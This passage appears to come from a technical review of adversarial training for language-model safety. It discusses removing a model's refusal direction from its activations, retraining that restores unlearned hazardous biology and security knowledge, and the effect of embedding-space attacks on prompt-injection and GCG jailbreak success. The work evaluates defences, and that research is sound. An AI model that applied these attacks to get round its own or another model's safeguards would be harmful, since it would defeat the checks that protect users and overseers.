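An attacker who has a model's weights can change its activations as well as its prompts. Earlier work had found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction in their activations, and that removing this direction stops them refusing. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this attack on Llama 2 7B. The latent-trained model resisted directions computed on other models better than models with ordinary or embedding-based safety training did, but it was more vulnerable than they were to the direction computed on itself. Latent training had concentrated refusal into a cleaner direction,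 which made the white-box attack more effective. Testing only transfer attacks would therefore have made the defence look stronger than it was, whereas for the ImageNet models of 2016 the white-box test was the misleading one.

Retraining is another attack outside the budget. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent training to help models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then briefly retrained them on two examples. The retraining closed an average of 59.9% of the gap to the original model, compared with 74.7% for models made to forget without latent training.

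Training on embedding attacks has also failed to help with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with ten adjustable embeddings in place of injected text, optimised for five or ten steps per example. In six configurations, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a baseline trained without optimised embeddings. The result covers only one model and one training objective, and freely adjustable embeddings differ from small perturbations of an existing prompt. Still, it shows that a low-compute attack in embedding space is not always a useful substitute for realistic text.

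Some developers therefore put real text back into the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token-level attacks to the embedding attacks and has a similar running time. The paper's own method keeps the embedding attack and gives more weight to the examples on which that attack does the most damage.

### One step compared with ten

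Xhonneux and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of one-step and multi-step training. They trained Gemma 2B with CAPO using a single attack step equal in size to the whole perturbation budget, and kept the other settings from the ten-step version. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Attack steps in training | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | GCG success |
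|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −62.5 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |

One-step training reduced accuracy slightly more than multi-step training did, but GCG succeeded on only 7.5% of the 40 requests instead of 17.5%, a difference of four requests. If passes are counted as in the paper, using one step would cut CAPO's computation to a quarter but CAT's only to about half, because most of CAT's training examples are ordinary requests that need no attack.

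This looks better than one-step training on CIFAR-10, but the test could have missed the failure that matters there. GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, so a model with masked gradients might resist GCG but still be easy to jailbreak in other ways. The one-step experiment has no reported results for PAIR, which uses no gradients, or for a many-step embedding attack within the training budget, which would be the direct equivalent of testing an FGSM-trained image classifier with PGD.

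The training conditions were also mild. CAPO fine-tunes a model for only 360 weight updates, whereas in one FGSM run on CIFAR-10 the first warning sign of catastrophic overfitting appeared after nearly 3,800. Updates to a pretrained language model and to a small image network are not equivalent, but a model that does not collapse in such a short run could still do so in a longer one or with a larger perturbation budget.
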